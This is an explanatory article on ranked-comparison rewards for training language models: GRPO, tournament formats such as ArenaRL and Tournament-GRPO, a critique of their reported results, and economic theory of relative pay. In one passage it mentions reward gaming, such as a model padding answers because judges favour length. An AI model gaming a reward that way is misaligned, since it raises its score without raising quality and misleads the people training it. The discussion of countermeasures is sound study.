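# Ranked-comparison rewards in AI training, and how noise, peer choice and gaming distort them

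## What is a reward built from ranked comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a checker or judge gives each answer a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. On a math problem, the checker can compare the final answer with the known solution, but there is no known solution for a research report or a travel plan. For such tasks, many methods published in 2025 and 2026 compare an answer with other answers and use its rank, or the share of the others it beats, as its reward.

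### How the training loop works

The model being trained is usually called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. One training step has five parts.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. They differ because the policy picks each word at random, according to its probabilities. The responses to one prompt form a group, and each is a groupmate of the others. For an agent, meaning a model that calls tools such as a search engine or a map service, a response is the whole sequence of actions together with the final answer.
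3. A checker or a judge gives each response a reward.
4. The program converts each reward into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.
5. The program changes the model's parameters to match, and the next step starts from the changed policy.

The change in part 5 follows the sum $\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$, where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $y_i$ and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives that response. A positive advantage pushes this probability up and a negative one down.

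Part 4 needs a yardstick. A reward of 0.8 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.5 and poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the usual reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses the mean reward of the group instead:

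$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $N$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every word of a response gets the same advantage. The full method also limits how much one update can gain from changing a word's probability, and it penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself.

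Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that group-relative methods of this kind are now the default for reinforcement learning on language models. They also restate the classical argument that subtracting the mean reward is safe. If the other responses in a group have no effect on a response's reward, subtracting the group's average makes the updates less noisy but leaves their average direction the same. This argument does not apply to rewards based on rank, because a response's rank depends on its groupmates by construction.

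Dividing by the standard deviation is more contested. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* classifies three well-known methods by how they use the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, a zero means all the answers in the group got the same mark, so the model can learn nothing from the group.

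### Why some tasks need a judge

When someone asks for a day trip that fits the travellers' budget, time window and tastes, a program can check the budget but not whether the plan is good, and many different plans may be equally good. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on travel planning and research reports, gives this as the reason for using a judge, usually another language model with a written list of criteria.

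A judge can score each output on its own or compare it with others. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a study of long research reports, includes both methods among its baselines. In the first, the judge gives each report a score from 0 to 10, and the score divided by 10 goes into the reward. This is an absolute reward because it doesn't depend on any other report. In the second, which gives a ranked reward, the judge compares every pair of reports on the same query and picks the better one. Each report's reward then uses its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins.

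The argument for comparing outputs is that absolute scores drift. An "8/10" for a piece of creative writing is ambiguous without a fixed reference, as *UniCreative* (2026) points out, whereas choosing between two pieces needs no scale. But comparisons don't measure how good a piece of work is, so the best of four bad reports still wins all its comparisons. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which tried pairwise and group ranking on software-engineering agents, lists the lack of an absolute quality scale that holds across tasks as a weakness of both.

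### From rank to reward

ArenaRL turns a ranking into rewards with a short formula. Rank the $N$ responses in a group, give the best one rank 0 and the worst rank $N-1$, and set

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

The best response gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. If the judge compares every pair and its verdicts are consistent, this reward equals the win rate, because a response with rank $k$ (counting from 0) beats $N-1-k$ of its $N-1$ groupmates. Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, and most of the work on tournament formats is about avoiding it. ArenaRL then uses GRPO's formula to turn these rewards into advantages.

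Suppose a judge scores four responses to one prompt at 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.20. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation 0.30.

| Judge score | Score minus group mean | Standardised score (GRPO) | Ranked reward | Ranked reward, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.19 | +0.63 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| 0.88 | +0.17 | +0.57 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 0.87 | +0.16 | +0.53 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.20 | −0.51 | −1.73 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

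The bad response pulls the mean well below the rewards of the three good ones. Subtracting the mean therefore gives the good responses upward pushes of nearly the same size, while the bad response gets the largest push, downward. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all four pushes but keeps their proportions. The policy learns to avoid whatever went wrong in the bad response, but learns almost nothing about which of the other three is best.

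If the fourth response scores 0.85 instead of 0.20, the standard deviation falls to 0.018 and the GRPO advantages become +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. The response that scored 0.87 now has a negative advantage instead of a clearly positive one, although the response and its score are unchanged. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give the same signs, but the largest advantage would be only 0.025, so this group would hardly change the policy. The two ranked columns in the table stay the same.

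Ranking protects the rest of the group from an outlier. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue for ranking on the grounds that standardised rewards are sensitive to outliers and to a badly calibrated reward model. Their method ranks the scores and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. But ranking ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so in the same table the step from 0.87 to 0.20 counts for as much as the step from 0.90 to 0.88. A ranked group without ties also has the same standard deviation however alike its responses are, so four near-identical responses produce as strong an update as four very different ones. Whether that helps depends on whether the judge can reliably distinguish a 0.88 response from a 0.87 one.

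### Relative training, absolute scores

The "relative" in GRPO's name refers to subtracting the group's mean from each reward. The rewards themselves can be absolute, such as a judge's score or the share of tests a program passes, and GRPO preserves the gaps between them up to a common factor. A ranked reward is itself computed by comparing responses, which discards the sizes of the gaps before GRPO's formula is applied.

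Another source of confusion is the Bradley-Terry reward model, the most common kind of learned reward. Engineers train it on comparisons. People, or another model, look at two responses $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$ and mark the better one, and the training fits a scoring function $r$ so that

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P(a \succ b \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wins. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance, and if $a$ scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time. Once trained, the model scores each response without comparing it to another, so the reward it gives in use is absolute.

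Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that comparisons determine the reward scores only up to an added constant. If the two responses in each training pair answer the same prompt, as they commonly do, this constant can differ between prompts, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Each response also appears in few comparisons. On a public chatbot leaderboard, each model had played more than 26,000 matches on average, while in reward modelling a response is typically compared with only one other, once.

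Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, since any transformation that preserves the order keeps the best response first. This holds for picking the best of several responses, but it does not fully apply to GRPO. In the table, converting the four scores to ranks preserves their order but reverses the sign of the third advantage. Choi and colleagues accept that the choice between scores and ranks matters and prefer ranks, arguing that a model trained on comparisons is more reliable about the order of responses than about how far apart their scores should be.

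In a third hybrid, a judge reads several responses at once and scores each one. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM* that these scores can shift when the set of candidates changes, so they are partly relative even though they look absolute.

### What a response competes against

Every ranked reward needs a comparison set, the responses that the program ranks a new response against. The recent methods draw this set from three sources.

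Comparing a response with its groupmates takes the least extra computation, because the program has already sampled them. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward a response in proportion to the number of groupmates it beats. They claim that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another, but this is only partly true. With a consistent judge, the counts in a group of four are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much the responses differ in quality. The average ranked reward in a group is also always one half, so it doesn't rise even if the policy doubles in quality, because the groupmates improve just as much.

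A reference set avoids this by standing still. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, sample responses from the starting model before training and score them with a reward model. During training, a new response gets as its reward the share of that reference distribution which its own score matches or beats:

$$R_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\{R(x,y') \le R(x,y)\}$$

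In this formula, $R$ is the original score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. A response that matches or beats 70 of 100 stored ones gets a reward of 0.70. The average reward starts near one half and can rise. Matrenok and colleagues describe their method as learning from absolute rewards. The input is an absolute score, but the policy receives a rank against stored responses as its reward. Wang and colleagues offer a version without scores, in which a judge compares each new response with a few anchors, here single responses written by a fixed earlier model.

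The remaining source is the outputs of other models. *Writing-RL* (2025) trains a model for long-form writing by comparing its texts with references from various language models. One of its tests used fixed sets of references that differed in quality. Against weak references, the policy soon won nearly every comparison, and the reward stopped carrying information. Against the best available ones, it won so rarely at the start that training became unstable. A fixed set cannot adapt as the policy improves, so the full method adjusts its references during training.

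### What a score is made of

ArenaRL treats the score that a judge gives as true utility plus noise. Splitting the noise in two makes the model more useful:

$$s_i = q_i + c + e_i$$

The observed score $s_i$ of response $i$ is the sum of its quality $q_i$, a common shock $c$ and judge noise $e_i$. Quality means how good the response is by the standard the designer cares about. The common shock moves the scores of all compared responses together, as a hard prompt or a lenient judge would. Judge noise is the random part that would come out differently if the judge looked again. Economists who studied pay by relative performance worked with the same split. Compare two responses and the common part disappears:

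$$s_i - s_j = (q_i - q_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

GRPO's centring and ranking both depend only on such differences, so a shock that all the responses share equally drops out of both. The noise remains and can be large. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score the same group of responses repeatedly and found that one response's scores varied between rounds about as much as the different responses varied among themselves. This result comes from a single example query, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

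A ranked reward would be a convenient way to train on tasks that nobody can grade if rank depended only on quality. There are three reasons to suspect that rank also depends on other things.

Ranks may pick up shocks, which can hit some responses harder than others, and noise, which can decide any close comparison. Wang and colleagues ask their judge the same question several times and take a majority vote, because single verdicts vary. They also have to repair cycles in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, which is called non-transitivity.

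A response's ranked reward also depends on which responses it is compared with. The response that scored 0.87 in the example received a ranked reward of 0.33. With the same text and score, it would have received 1 if the other responses in its group had scored 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20.

The last is gaming, which means raising the reward without raising quality. *UniCreative* predicts that comparisons will reduce it, including the habit of padding answers because judges like length. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also rewards responses for winning comparisons, but it takes two precautions against distorted verdicts. The judge sees each pair in both orders, in case position affects the verdict, and the shortest winner gets the largest reward. The score model supports this caution, because a length bonus raises only the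 longer response's score, so subtracting one score from the other does not remove it.

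## How are the rankings produced, and do they train better models?

Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons in a group of eight responses and 120 in a group of sixteen. For each comparison, a large language model must process two long texts. Most methods therefore skip some comparisons and infer the missing part of the ranking. This reduces the computation needed for training but changes which responses get the reward.

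### Five formats for a group of eight

Zhang and colleagues tried five tournament formats for ArenaRL, all built from the same kind of match. The judge reads the prompt, a list of criteria and two responses, including their reasoning steps and tool calls, and scores each response. The program calls the judge twice per match, reversing the order of the responses the second time, so that any bonus for coming first goes to both. It then adds up each response's two scores, and the response with the higher total wins.

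The round-robin compares all 28 pairs of responses and ranks the responses by win rate. Zhang and colleagues use it as the standard for formats that need fewer comparisons.

Anchor-based ranking needs seven comparisons to rank eight responses. The policy writes one response, the anchor, by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next word, and samples the other seven at random. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor, and the program ranks all eight by score, using the anchor's average over its seven comparisons. The judge never compares two sampled responses directly, so their order depends on scores from separate comparisons. The method therefore works only if the judge uses the same scale each time, a weakness it shares with absolute scoring.

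Seeded single elimination uses the anchor-based ranking to draw up a knockout bracket, in which the first seed meets the eighth. Four quarter-finals, two semi-finals and a final add 7 comparisons, for a total of 14. The final decides first and second place. The losing semi-finalists take third and fourth, and the losing quarter-finalists take fifth to eighth, with average scores from earlier matches deciding the order within each tier.

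The seeding matters because a response that loses its first match can finish no higher than fifth, which limits its reward to at most 0.43 under ArenaRL's formula. If the draw were random, the second-best response would have a three-in-seven chance of meeting the best one before the final, even if the judge never made a mistake.

In double elimination, a response that loses once moves to a losers' bracket and drops out only after a second loss. This already takes about 14 comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues drew the bracket at random rather than also seeding it.

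In the Swiss format, every response plays all three rounds. Each round has four matches, for 12 comparisons in all, and the program pairs responses that have the same record so far. Usually one response finishes with three wins, three finish with two wins, three with one win, and one with no wins. The program breaks ties by adding up the wins of each response's opponents.

| Format | Comparisons for eight responses | Mean win rate on Open-Travel (%) |
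|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9 |

The win rates come from models that Zhang and colleagues trained with each format. All started from the same copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, which had already been trained to imitate 2,600 example responses. The test, Open-Travel, has 250 travel-planning queries in Chinese. Two judge models compare the trained model's response to each query with one from a strong commercial model. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model wins, excluding ties, so a model as good as the commercial one would score 50%.

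Every format beat the starting model by more than 11 points, but the order among the five is much less certain. Their win rates span only 5.1 points, and with 250 queries, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of roughly 3 points, not counting any variation between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination estimates advantages almost as accurately as the full round-robin. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared the trained models' win rates and not the rankings themselves. Seeded single elimination beat the round-robin on two of the five types of query. They suggest that seeding protects good responses from unlucky early pairings. That could explain a lead over double elimination, but a round-robin has no unlucky pairings because every response meets every other. Chance seems a likelier explanation for the two wins over the round-robin.

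Group size affected the win rate more than the format did. With seeded single elimination, the win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of sixteen. The increase from eight to sixteen added 9.3 percentage points but doubled the number of responses the policy had to generate for each prompt.

### Points from repeated tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* uses no seeding. Its program draws the matches at random and runs the whole tournament several times:

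1. The program shuffles the eight responses and divides them into matches of equal size.
2. For each match, the judge reads the responses together with criteria written for that prompt, and picks a fixed number of winners.
3. Each winner gets one point and goes on to the next round, for which the program shuffles again.
4. The tournament ends when the number of winners has fallen to a set limit.
5. The program runs $M$ tournaments in this way and adds up each response's points.
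6. It rescales the totals so that the best response in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

The rescaling in step 6 is called min-max normalisation. If $s_i$ is the total of response $i$, and $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group, its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero. The program adds 1 if the response follows the required layout, and GRPO's formula turns the sum into an advantage.

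The experiments use two versions of the tournament. In the two-way version, each match has two responses and one winner, and the tournament takes 7 calls to the judge. In the four-way version, each match has four responses and two winners, and the tournament takes 3 calls, stopping when two responses are left.

These tournaments don't give the same rewards as a round-robin, however often the program repeats them. Suppose the judge always picks the better response. Counting all the possible draws then gives the rewards that each version approaches as $M$ grows:

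| True place in the group | Round-robin | Two-way tournament | Four-way tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two-way version concentrates the reward on the winner. After GRPO's standardisation, the best response has an advantage of +2.32, compared with +1.53 in a round-robin. The four-way version gives the best and second-best responses the same reward, because both always survive to the end. So an experiment that compares tournaments with round-robins changes both the spacing of the rewards and the number of comparisons, and either could cause a difference in results.

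The judge runs at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so it should produce much the same verdict when given the same responses in the same order. Repeating the comparisons therefore mainly averages out chance differences in which responses are compared and in what order.

Repeating the tournament also removes its savings in calls. A single two-way tournament is listed at 7 calls per prompt, so running it four times ($M = 4$) takes 28, as many as comparing all pairs, and running it eight times ($M = 8$) takes 56. However, the number of calls is only a rough guide to training time. Training took 88.6 hours with all pairs and 59.7 hours with a single two-way tournament per prompt. It took only 11.5 hours with each response scored by itself, even though that method is listed at 8 calls per prompt.

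### ArenaRL against absolute scores

ArenaRL's main result is a win rate of 41.8% on Open-Travel, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with absolute scores and 17.2% for GSPO, a related method. All three used the same judge model and criteria, but the judge was given only the final answers in the two baselines, while in ArenaRL it was also given the reasoning and tool calls. The experiment therefore changes both the scoring method and the judge's input, and no run tests absolute scores on complete responses.

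This matters more because the two evaluating models grade both the reasoning and the answer. ArenaRL's training also rewarded the reasoning, which the baselines' rewards left out.

GRPO's 16.4% is also the model's score before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to judge noise, which they say obscures the real differences between responses. They may be right, but absolute scores do improve models elsewhere, including in Tournament-GRPO's experiments. A large lead over a baseline that did not improve is weak evidence of how ranking compares with absolute scoring that works.

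On Open-DeepResearch, a test of 100 research-report queries, ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons and GRPO 25.2%. These rates need careful interpretation because they count only queries for which the model produced a valid answer. ArenaRL did so for 99% of the queries and GRPO for 17%, mostly because long searches exceeded the amount of text the model can handle. GRPO's win rate is therefore based on only 17 answers, which may well be for the easier queries.

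| Training method | Valid answers (%) | Win rate among valid answers (%) | Win rate if invalid answers count as losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 32 | 16.7 | 5.3 |
| GRPO | 17 | 25.2 | 4.3 |
| GSPO | 21 | 25.2 | 5.3 |
| ArenaRL | 99 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

The last column is the product of the other two. On this measure, ArenaRL's lead grows and GRPO's apparent gain over the model trained only by imitation disappears. The column also suggests that much of what the model learned from ArenaRL was to finish within its limits. This is a real improvement, but a judge doesn't need to make fine distinctions to tell a finished report from an unfinished one.

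Some of the detailed results suggest that the extra material the judge saw doesn't fully explain ArenaRL's lead over GRPO. The lead was larger on clarity, a property of the final text (50 points), than on tool use, a matter of process (42 points). The writing experiments are probably a cleaner comparison because they involve no tool calls. Across three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for the starting model.

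One of the two evaluating models, Qwen3-Max, was also ArenaRL's judge during training. The other was Claude 4 Sonnet, from a different company. Zhang and colleagues report only the average of the two, so readers cannot tell whether ArenaRL's lead was smaller when Claude 4 Sonnet judged. Human evaluators agreed with the models' verdicts 73.9% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that ArenaRL did not merely learn its judge's preferences. The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns verdicts in general, and the win rates still come from the two models.

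Zhang and colleagues also tested ArenaRL on data from Amap, a Chinese map service that took part in the study. On open-ended planning, what they call the core business metric rose from 69% to 80%, but they don't define it, so it is hard to know what improved.

### Tournament-GRPO's results

With a ranked reward, the training curve can't show whether the policy is improving. *Tournament-GRPO* explains that the responses a report has to beat change with every draw and every update. The curve can therefore stay flat while the policy improves, or rise without any improvement. The study relies instead on an outside test, the Deep Research Bench, which makes the choice of evaluator especially important.

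The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B was the judge and also graded the main results. The table gives the overall scores after the first and second passes through the training data, at steps 600 and 1100. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 32.13.

| Tournaments per prompt ($M$) | Two-way, step 600 | Two-way, step 1100 | Four-way, step 600 | Four-way, step 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
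| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The all-pairs baseline used the same judge, criteria and data as the absolute-score baselines, so it is a fairer test of comparing responses versus scoring them individually than the one in ArenaRL. At step 600 it scored 46.25, ahead of the best absolute-score baseline at 42.79. By step 1100 it had lost that lead, scoring 50.57 against 50.71 for GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises the scores for each criterion separately.

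The all-pairs result was 4.38 points above GDPO, the strongest baseline. The abstract gives this lead as 4.52 points, which is the gap between the all-pairs result and a lower score of 55.09.

The slip is small. A bigger problem is that 55.09 is the score of the best of ten tournament settings, picked by their scores on the test itself, while each baseline had a single setting. The ten settings average 51.8 at step 1100, about one point above GDPO, and four score below GDPO. Their standard deviation is 3.1 points. If all of that spread came from random differences between training runs, we would expect the best of ten to score nearly 5 points above the average.

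Each result comes from a single training run, so the data can't directly show how much of the difference between settings is luck. More tournaments per prompt should give a more precise ranking, yet the two-way scores at step 600 rise to 52.3 at $M = 3$ and then fall to 46.3 at $M = 4$. The study's explanation is that the best $M$ depends on the stage of training and the form of the tournament. But the four-way version with $M = 3$, which did badly at both steps here, was the best setting at step 1100 in the experiment with a smaller policy. This looks more like variation between runs than an effect of using three tournaments.

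Grading noise is unlikely to be the cause. Repeating the evaluation of the same trained models three times, with another judge, changed the overall scores by less than a tenth of a point. These repeats do not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

The best evidence for tournaments comes from that other judge, Qwen3-30B, which had no part in training these models and regraded the ones from step 600. The tournament models, apparently those from the four-way version, scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for GDPO. The order of the baselines also changed. GRPO with a separate score for each criterion, which had been the best absolute method, scored lowest of the trained models at 24.2. So the tournaments' advantage does not depend on using the training judge as the evaluator, although both judges belong to the Qwen family and no human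 raters took part. The 55.09 result comes from step 1100, which the second judge did not grade.

On HealthBench-Professional, a test from a different field, the difference between tournaments and all pairs nearly disappears. The four two-way settings scored between 51.1 and 52.5, averaging 51.6, and all pairs scored 51.7. Both did slightly better than the best absolute score, 50.6.

### Does the gain come from the ranks themselves?

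A tournament changes both the judge's task and the form of the reward. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) changed only the form of the reward. They used a reward model to score each response separately, then gave GRPO either those scores or evenly spaced ranks computed from them with ArenaRL's formula. Choi and colleagues' GOPO also starts from ordinary scores and discards the gaps between them.

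For a small model trained on writing tasks, the conversion made little difference. Its WritingBench score rose from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with another. Training with a new reward model that takes four responses together and outputs their order gave a much larger improvement, with a score of 81.33.

Either the joint reading or the training data could explain this, because the models differed in both. Niu and colleagues trained their ranking model on ranked responses to 10,000 prompts, while the two scoring models came ready-made from other developers. The comparison does not include a scoring model trained on the same 10,000 prompts, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

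Their mathematics experiments allow a stricter check because the final score is based on answer keys. Their method for mathematics, RLRR, always ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. It groups the correct responses by length into bands of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and ranks the shorter bands first, and the ranking model orders the responses within each band. Most of these tests used a version that adds a small bonus, based on rank, to the ordinary mark for a right or wrong answer.

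As a control, Niu and colleagues ranked correct responses above incorrect ones but ordered the responses within each group at random. The average score over four mathematics tests was 36.3 for GRPO, 37.5 for the random order and 38.0 for the ranking model. The random order therefore achieved about 70% of the ranking model's gain over GRPO without any judgement of quality beyond right and wrong.

A random order probably helps because of groups in which every answer is correct. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal, but it still changes the policy when its answers are ranked. Niu and colleagues also limit the penalty on any correct response to almost zero, so an all-correct group makes some correct answers more likely and barely pushes down the others.

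Their results for different group sizes fit this explanation. With groups of eight answers, RLRR averaged 55.3 over eight mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 54.3. With groups of sixteen, which are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, both averaged 55.4.

### Win counts in place of probabilities

RRC tests how to get a reward from a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The usual method, which Wang and colleagues use as their baseline, compares each response with the policy's greedy response and uses the probability the judge assigns to the response being better as the reward. But once the judge has reasoned its way to a conclusion, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better the response is. RRC instead counts the response's wins against either its seven groupmates or eight anchors.

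Wang and colleagues trained the judge on about 40,500 human-labelled comparisons, then used the judge to train Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their results for the larger of two judges and a policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval2 measures how often a model's answers to everyday requests are preferred to a commercial model's, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers.

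| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | AlpacaEval2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Probability of winning | 8 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins against groupmates | 28 | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Wins against groupmates, majority of 8 votes | 224 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, majority of 8 votes | 512 | 41.3 | 48.6 |

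The group size, the number of anchors and the number of votes determine the number of calls, if the program compares every pair of groupmates. For a group of eight, using anchors takes fewer calls than comparing all the groupmates only when there are three anchors or fewer, although Wang and colleagues present anchors as the way to save calls. With eight anchors, it takes more than twice as many.

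The main reported improvement on AlpacaEval2, from 35.8 to 41.3, includes the effect of the eight votes. Without voting, the anchor method scores 39.4. That score still doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks instead of probabilities, because the baseline compares each response with one other text and the anchor method compares it with eight. Averaging the baseline's probabilities over the same eight anchors would have shown whether counting wins helps in itself or the gain comes from the extra comparisons.

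The evaluation is more independent than in most of the other experiments. GPT-5, which had no role in training, judged the AlpacaEval2 answers, with scores corrected for answer length. Wang and colleagues chose which version of each model to test by its results on a separate set of 500 prompts. As in the other studies, the main results give one figure per setting, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

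MATH-500 scores do not depend on a judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment with two sizes of judge and with policies that did or did not reason first. In all four combinations, anchors without voting beat the best method that did not use ranks, by between 1.6 and 4.2 points. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single difference is convincing, and the four are not independent because they share the same test problems. Still, all four favor anchors without voting, and this cannot be because the evaluator shares the training judge's taste, though it could be because of the larger number of comparisons.

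## Which disturbances does ranking cancel, and what is lost with them?

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists studied why a comparison can give a better signal than a score, because employers face this problem when they set pay. An employer sees how much a salesperson sold but not how hard they worked, and sales also depend on the market. If everyone in the region sold little, the market was probably bad, so comparing the salesperson with colleagues helps the employer judge that person's work. Economists call this relative performance evaluation.

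### What economists proved about pay

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that comparing workers is useful only for the information it provides, not for the competition it creates. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, summarise his further result that if a shared shock adds the same amount to everyone's output, or multiplies it by the same factor, the group's average output contains all the information the outputs can give about the shock. The best contract then depends only on the worker's own output and the average. GRPO uses the corresponding two numbers when it subtracts the group mean from a reward.

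Whether a colleague's success should count against a worker depends on how their results are correlated. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) models two workers who each succeed or fail at their own project. If outside conditions push both results the same way, the employer does best to reward a worker for succeeding when the other fails. If conditions push the results in opposite directions, rewarding joint success is better. If the results are independent, each worker's pay should depend only on their own result.

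Rank is a cruder instrument than the average because it ignores margins. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared prizes for rank with piece rates, which pay for each unit of output. In their basic model, two workers with the same costs decide how much to invest in their skills, without colluding. Output is skill $\mu$ plus luck. The worker with the higher output gets the prize $W_1$ and the other gets $W_2$, whatever the margin. Each worker invests until the cost of a little more skill, $k'(\mu)$, equals what it adds to their expected prize:

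$$k'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

Here $g(0)$ is the probability density of a tie in luck, which sets how much a little extra skill raises the chance of winning. The employer can choose the gap between the prizes so that the right-hand side equals the value of the extra skill. In this basic case, workers then invest exactly as much as under piece rates and, if they don't mind risk, are equally well off.

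The choice between piece rates and contests matters once workers dislike risk and some of the error is shared. Lazear and Rosen add an error that affects everyone in the same activity. Under piece rates, a worker's pay varies with both the shared error and their own, so the relevant variance is the sum of the two. In a contest, the shared error cancels but the opponent's individual error is added, so the variance is twice that of the individual error. The contest is therefore less noisy only if the shared error varies more than the individual one. One of their examples of a shared error is a supervisor whose biased assessments affect all workers similarly, as a lenient judge model's would.

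Lower variance doesn't guarantee that workers prefer contests. Lazear and Rosen could not find a general rule for which pay scheme risk-averse workers prefer. In their examples, the preference depends on the worker's wealth, because a two-person contest always leaves one worker well below the average income.

Green and Stokey obtained more general results by comparing the best possible tournament with the best possible individual contract. They assume any number of identical risk-averse workers, an employer who doesn't mind risk, and a shock that adds the same amount to every worker's output. Without a shared shock, individual contracts do at least as well as any tournament. For each level of output, the employer can pay a fixed amount that the worker values as much as the uncertain reward that output would have earned in the tournament. This keeps the incentive to work and removes the luck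 of having strong or weak opponents.

If the shared shock varies enough, the best tournament instead beats the best individual contract. As the number of workers grows, the tournament also approaches what an employer could achieve by observing the shock directly. The tournament is practical because the employer can design it without knowing how the shock is distributed. Someone training a model with a judge is in a similar position, since they rarely know in advance how lenient the judge will be on a given prompt.

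Some of this theory doesn't apply to training, because a language model doesn't dislike risk or weigh effort against a prize. The training program changes the model's behaviour only after the reward arrives. The argument about information still applies. Noise in the reward makes each update less accurate, so training needs more responses to achieve the same result.

### When a comparison is less noisy than a score

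In the score model from the first section, $s_i = q_i + c + e_i$, let $C$ be the variance of the common shock $c$, $E$ the variance of the individual noise $e_i$, and $Q$ the variance of quality $q_i$ among the policy's responses to a prompt. Assume that the shock, noise and quality vary independently and that the shock affects every response equally.

An absolute score misses the response's quality by $c + e_i$, so its error has variance $C + E$. Now subtract the mean score of $n$ peers, marked with a bar:

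$$s_i - \bar{s} = q_i - \bar{q} + e_i - \bar{e}$$

The shock has gone, but the peers' average quality and average noise have come in. As a measure of $q_i$, apart from a constant, the difference has an error variance of $E + (E+Q)/n$. The comparison is less noisy than the absolute score only if

$$C > \frac{E+Q}{n}$$

With $E = Q = 1$, the thresholds are as follows.

| Number of peers | The common shock's variance must exceed | Error variance of the comparison |
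|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

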